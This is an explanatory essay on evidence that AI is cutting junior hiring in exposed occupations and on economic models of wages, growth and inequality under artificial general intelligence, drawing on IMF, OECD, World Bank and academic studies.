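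To rule out other causes, the economists controlled for shocks to individual firms, so a company that was cutting staff of every kind would not by itself produce the result. The gap remained when they excluded technology firms and jobs that people can do remotely. It was concentrated in occupations where AI mostly automates work, and it appeared much more in employment than in pay.

The gap has kept growing, from 13% in the first version of the study to 19% in August 2026, when Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported the new figure in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. They still saw no widespread loss of jobs across the economy. The 19% is relative to employment in the less exposed group, so it does not mean that a fifth of these young people have lost their jobs to AI. If employment in the less exposed group had grown by 10%, for example, a 19% gap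 would mean that employment in the exposed group had fallen by about 11%.

These controls only partly address the OECD's objection. In an economic slowdown, a firm could stop hiring junior analysts but keep hiring junior warehouse staff, and controlling for the firm's overall fortunes would not remove that difference. Knowing which firms use AI helps separate AI's effects from the economy's.

*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) uses monthly wage records to track Danish firms that first used AI in 2023. These firms were already larger than others, so the study compared each firm's employment with its own earlier trend. Relative to those trends, adopters had fallen 6% further behind than other firms after two years, and 11% further behind by late 2025. The gap came from reduced hiring, not layoffs. The shortfall was 25% in AI-exposed occupations and 7% in others,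 and wages did not change.

All of the Danish effect came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent employees, whereas the OECD's brief associates greater risk with large employers. One possible reason is that the surveys ask whether a firm has made any AI-related cuts, and a firm with thousands of employees is more likely to have made some. The Danish study measures how far employment has fallen below its expected path, and a few missing hires make a large percentage difference to a small firm. Denmark may also differ from the countries in the surveys.

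Evidence from other countries is mixed. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that, since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others, but total headcount had not discernibly fallen. This is close to the American pattern. A Statistics Canada study covered in the news in November compared hiring across occupations and found no broad evidence that AI had cut it substantially. Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which fits the OECD's view that the wider economy is responsible.

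The IMF also reported in October 2026 that employers' demand for workers in highly exposed occupations in Asia and the Pacific had fallen by about 10%. Demand can fall well before employment does, because firms can stop recruiting while keeping existing staff. Freelance work adjusts faster. Gmyrek and colleagues cite research by Demirci and others, which found that online job postings for tasks such as writing and coding fell by 21% relative to manual-intensive work.

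AI is probably reducing junior hiring in some occupations, at least in the US and Denmark. But the evidence does not support the claim that AI is the main reason young people in rich countries are finding it harder to get work. The American gap is compatible with the OECD's findings because the gap concerns the jobs young people get in particular occupations, while the OECD's findings concern how many young people are out of work overall.

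### How youth hiring can fall while total employment holds steady

The simplest reason is that the affected group is small. Suppose that workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations make up 2% of a country's workforce. If their employment is 19% lower than it would otherwise have been, total employment is only about 0.4% lower, even if none of them finds other work. Ordinary job growth elsewhere can easily offset a loss of that size. Many do find other work, often in a less exposed occupation, so the effect on total employment is smaller still.

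Firms may also hire experienced people while taking on fewer beginners. Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026) describes a study in which companies adopting AI increased their senior staff by 6.7% over five years, while junior employment fell by 3%. Older people are also working more for other reasons. According to the OECD, workers aged 55 to 64 account for about two-thirds of the rise in its members' average employment rate between early 2024 and early 2026, and those aged 25 to 54 for the other third. The employment rate of 15- to 24-year-olds fell.

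The Danish study found that the small firms that cut back after adopting AI employ too few people to affect total national employment. Industries with high exposure to AI did lose jobs, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of that loss to firms' adoption of AI.

Reduced hiring also takes time to shrink a workforce. If a firm with 100 employees loses 10% of its staff each year and starts replacing only half of those who leave, it will have 95 employees after one year and about 86 after three, without laying anyone off. Existing staff may notice little, but newcomers will find half as many openings. Green described this delay in 2023. Employment can therefore be steady today and still fall more sharply later if firms keep hiring at the lower rate.

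## Where economists who expect AGI disagree

The IMF, the OECD and the World Bank mostly study AI that takes over some tasks and leaves the rest to people. Other economists ask what would happen under artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all the cognitive work that people can do. Some also include physical work done by robots. Not all of them think AGI is near, but in their models, once it arrives, wages depend on what it costs a machine to do the same work, and most income goes to the owners of capital.

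The IMF published an early article on this view in its own magazine. *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (Korinek, 2023) set out three scenarios: business as usual, AGI within 20 years and AGI within five. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, was highly uncertain and gave each a probability of more than 10%.

### Why the usual methods would stop working

Exposure measures are useful when AI can do some jobs much better than others. Under AGI nearly every job is exposed, so ranking jobs by exposure no longer shows which workers are safe. The IMF note's 40% figure would not reflect this change because its cutoff for exposure is the median.

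The IMF staff's simulation of inequality has a similar problem. The simulated fall in the labour share is based on Britain's experience with routine automation, when displaced workers could still move to tasks that machines could not do, but AGI would be able to do most of those tasks.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, argue that new jobs only recombine very small tasks that people already did. Prompt engineering sounds new, but it consists of deciding what one wants from an AI system, typing instructions, reading the result and judging it. A machine that can do all the small tasks can also do any new job made from them. The argument assumes that these small tasks never change, but it is a serious challenge to the usual view that technology will create new kinds of work as it always has.

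### How wages could rise and then collapse

In Korinek and Suh's model, the economy needs every task, and a shortage of one holds back the rest. Workers can do every task, but machines can do only those below a difficulty threshold that rises over time. Firms therefore use machines wherever they can and move workers to the remaining tasks.

Let K be the amount of capital, L the number of workers and Φ the share of tasks that machines can do. One unit of capital does as much work as one worker. Then

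capital per automated task = K ÷ Φ

labour per remaining task = L ÷ (1 − Φ)

While the first number is larger than the second, workers are scarce and earn more than machines do. Once the two are equal, a firm has no reason to pay more for a worker than for a machine, so the wage falls to what a machine earns.

The table shows the results of the model's equations for one of the paper's examples, which has ten units of capital per worker and tasks that depend strongly on each other. It gives output and wages as multiples of their levels without automation.

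| Tasks automated | Capital per automated task | Labour per remaining task | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 20 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 80% | 12.5 | 5 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 83% | 12 | 5.9 | 8.6 | 6.7 | 78% |
| 91% | 11 | 11 | 11 | 1 | 9% |

In this model, automation raises wages for a long time because plentiful machine output makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Wages then fall by about 85%, even though there are still tasks that only people can do. Stable jobs and rising pay therefore wouldn't mean that the collapse is far off, and the mostly reassuring employment figures for 2026 can't rule it out.

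The example holds capital fixed. In the full model, people also invest, which adds machines and makes workers scarce again, so wages depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. With the paper's main settings, wages grow by about 2% a year if firms automate 1% of the remaining tasks annually. Wages grow fastest when firms automate 9% of the remaining tasks a year, and above 18%, automation outpaces investment. If machines can eventually do every task, wages collapse however much people save.

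### Whether workers end up poorer than today

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, reaches a similar limit with a different argument. He assumes that enough computing power can do all valuable work, including physical work. No employer would then pay a person more than the cost of the computing power that could do the job. In an invented example, if the computing needed to do an accountant's work costs $30,000 a year, an accountant can earn at most $30,000. Wages do not fall to zero, because computing power is scarce and has other uses. But as the stock of computing power grows, the economy grows while wages stay near this ceiling, so the labour share tends towards zero.

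Restrepo nevertheless concludes that workers as a group would earn more than before AGI. He argues that if they could do better in a zone without AGI, an efficient economy would already have moved some of them there. In *Discussion*, a published reply, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call this benefit "much less assured". Restrepo starts from an economy with no automation, whereas today's economy is already partly automated.

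In the table, the wage after the collapse is no lower than it was without automation, as Restrepo's argument requires, but it is far below its peak, and people living through the change would compare it with that peak.

An AGI-free zone would also need land, energy and minerals, and would have to outbid the owners of machines for them. Restrepo accepts that the proof fails if such resources are scarce, but expects AGI to help expand their supply. Korinek and Suh are more pessimistic. When they add to their model a resource in fixed supply, whose owners receive 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and after 25 years workers are no longer scarcer than machines.

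### Whether people will keep some jobs for people

The IMF staff's more hopeful results for workers rely on complementarity, which depends partly on the skill an occupation requires and partly on whether society insists that a human do the work. AGI would have the skills, so workers would be protected only where society still insisted on a human, and Cazzaniga and colleagues expect that insistence to change too.

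Korinek and Suh call the protected occupations "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. If there were enough of these jobs, wages could keep growing even after full automation became possible. Restrepo doubts that people would insist on humans for long, and asks whether parents would deny a sick child the best medical care because it lacked a human touch. Thompson and colleagues give sport as a counterexample, arguing that a faster machine can't replace an athlete because spectators value human struggle and achievement.

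The example of sport shows that some human work would survive, but not that wages in general would hold up. They would do so only if such work employed very large numbers of people and attracted more spending as the economy grew. Restrepo thinks growth could continue without any expansion of live performance, hospitality or the courts, so people might keep these jobs without getting pay rises. Thompson and colleagues, however, point to evidence that people spend differently as they get richer, for example on health care, education and entertainment. If people want humans to provide these services, wages could rise a lot.

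This disagreement is mostly about what people will prefer in the future, which exposure indexes do not measure. For that reason, the share of jobs in advanced economies that the IMF note classes as high exposure and high complementarity, 27%, is a poor guide to how many jobs would survive AGI.

### Whether AI will reach manual work

Poorer countries look relatively safe in the World Bank's estimates because so many of their people do manual work. In the Bank's robotics scenario, they lose much of that protection by 2035.

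Korinek and Suh give a reason to expect progress in AI to carry over to robots. Walking over uneven ground feels effortless to people but takes a great deal of computation, so a lack of computing power is part of what holds robots back, as it is for other AI. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the AI researcher Ege Erdil expects that by next year AI will control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

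A robot that can fold laundry is still a long way from one that can rewire an old house, and a robot that could do the rewiring would also have to be cheaper than a person. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already automate. It found that even if the cost of automation halved every year, it would make economic sense to employ people for some of these tasks for decades.

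Manual workers could suffer even if robots arrive late. In another of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, AI quickly automates a large share of tasks, such as office work, but many harder tasks remain. Wages collapse and start growing again only around the ninth year, when investment has caught up. Korinek and Suh treat all workers as interchangeable, so displaced office workers immediately compete for the remaining jobs. In reality, an accountant cannot quickly become an electrician. This would protect electricians' pay for a while but leave accountants worse off than in the model.

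### How fast it could happen

Georgieva expects an extra half a percentage point of annual growth, which would make the world about 5% richer after ten years than it would otherwise be. In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, growth eventually reaches 18% a year, and an economy growing that fast would become more than five times as large in ten years.

The 18% should not be read as a forecast. It follows from a short formula:

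growth = (return on capital − depreciation − impatience) ÷ 2

The economists assume that capital produces half its own value each year, loses 10% to wear and tear, and belongs to households that discount the future by 4% a year. Annual growth is then (50% − 10% − 4%) ÷ 2, or 18%, where the 2 reflects how strongly households prefer steady consumption. If capital produced only 30% of its value, growth would be 8%. The claim that a shortage of workers would no longer limit growth depends less on these numbers.

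Forecasts of when AI could reach this level differ widely. Earlier this year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel still expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as next year. He argues that AI will soon be as good as the best AI researchers and will then make many years of progress in one.

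Erdil is more cautious, giving about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. His opponent in the debate, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Patel's date of 2030 and Erdil's date of 2040 are closer than they look because they refer to different milestones. AI could outperform every expert years before firms have built enough robots and data centres to replace most workers. Even Erdil's date is early enough to matter for policy, since someone who is 30 now would be 44 in 2040.

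Some people who use AI at work find such forecasts hard to believe, including one reader who told Patel that they did not see this in their own job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) largely agrees about current systems, which lack basic learning abilities, making them less productive. The forecast therefore depends on AI research removing this weakness, and today's office software is only limited evidence about whether it will.

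Slower gains in computing power may also slow AI progress. According to Thompson and colleagues, microprocessors' performance per dollar improved by 48% a year in 1994–2004 but by only 8% a year in 2008–2013. But they also report that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have.

Restrepo shows that automation's effect on workers depends on what delays it. If AI can already do a job but computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and wages adjust smoothly. If computing power is plentiful and firms are waiting for a technical advance, pay in an occupation can drop suddenly when the advance comes. Unemployment insurance and retraining, which the IMF recommends, are much better suited to the gradual case.

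Korinek advises governments to watch AI benchmarks, investment and adoption as well as employment, which may react late. In the model, the boom in output and the collapse in wages have the same cause, so a general fall in wages without a large rise in growth would be evidence against the model.

### Who owns the capital

How much workers gain from growth depends on the labour share. Suppose a country produces 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners of capital 40. If output rises by 16% and the labour share falls by 5.5 points, as in the IMF note's most favourable scenario, workers receive about 63 and owners of capital about 53.

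| Labour share | Output | Workers' income | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 54.5% | 110 | 60 (no change) | 50 (+25%) |
| 54.5% | 116 | 63 (+5%) | 53 (+32%) |
| 20% | 100 | 20 (−67%) | 80 (+100%) |
| 20% | 300 | 60 (no change) | 240 (+500%) |

If the labour share fell to 20%, output would have to triple for workers to break even. That would take about 55 years at 2% growth but less than seven at 18%. Workers would fare worst if AI became good enough to replace most of them while growth stayed close to today's rate.

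Many workers also own some capital, such as a home or a pension, but not nearly enough to make up for this. Trammell and Patel (2025) report in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and that 42% own no shares. The US Gini coefficient is 42 for income and 75 for wealth. If all income came from capital, the income figure would rise to about 75 even if every kind of capital earned the same return. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 63, in South Africa in 2014.

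The economist Philip Trammell and Patel expect the gap to keep widening after that. In the past, the inequality that came from accumulating capital partly corrected itself, because when there are more hammers than hands, an extra hammer is worth little and the people who can use one earn more. Robots that need no workers stay useful as they multiply, so rich families who save more and find better investments can keep pulling ahead.

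Their remedy is a progressive tax on capital, ideally worldwide. A country acting alone would struggle, because investors could put their new money elsewhere. If an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one raises its tax, the investor can direct all new investment to the other. The low-tax country would then have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after around a decade at a 5% return, or after a year at a 100% return. Taxes on land and minerals avoid this problem, but natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income.

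Capital taxes would also reduce output, as in the model by Rockall and colleagues. Trammell and Patel expect the damage to be greater in an automated economy, where growth depends on saving. But they think redistribution would be easier in one respect, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) stresses that their essay combines many separate questions, including how easily machines replace workers and who ends up paying a tax.

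Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the returns. In the example above, if the labour share fell to 20% and output did not grow, a public fund would need to own half of all capital to replace workers' lost income. If output doubled, an eighth would be enough. This calculation ignores any effect on investment, but it suggests that rapid growth would make compensation affordable.

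Whether governments would provide it is much less certain. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI could gain overwhelming political power, which is a reason to create the fund or the tax early. Korinek proposes starting with a small basic income that governments can increase if wages fall.

### How the IMF and the World Bank treat AGI

Georgieva takes the possibility of very powerful AI seriously, mainly as a safety issue. In October 2026 she shared a panel in Bangkok with Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and they mostly agreed. According to Kurtenbach, Georgieva compared AI to a Formula 1 car that needs barriers to protect the crowd, and Clark replied that the race was at night and the cars might have no brakes. The IMF staff's published scenarios for inequality are much less extreme.

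In the foreword to the *World Development Report*, the World Bank's Indermit Gill tells developing economies to "tune out much of this noise", which includes Silicon Valley's race to build a machine that outthinks people. This is sensible as spending advice. A country that lacks reliable electricity has better uses for its money than a giant language model, and cheap tools for farmers and nurses are useful whether or not AGI arrives.

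It is less convincing as a guide to the risks, because AGI built elsewhere would still affect poor countries. Many of them have grown quickly by importing machinery and know-how that made their underused workers more productive. Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would end this catch-up growth, since investors would no longer need the workers. Each country's income would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with, and poor countries have the least.
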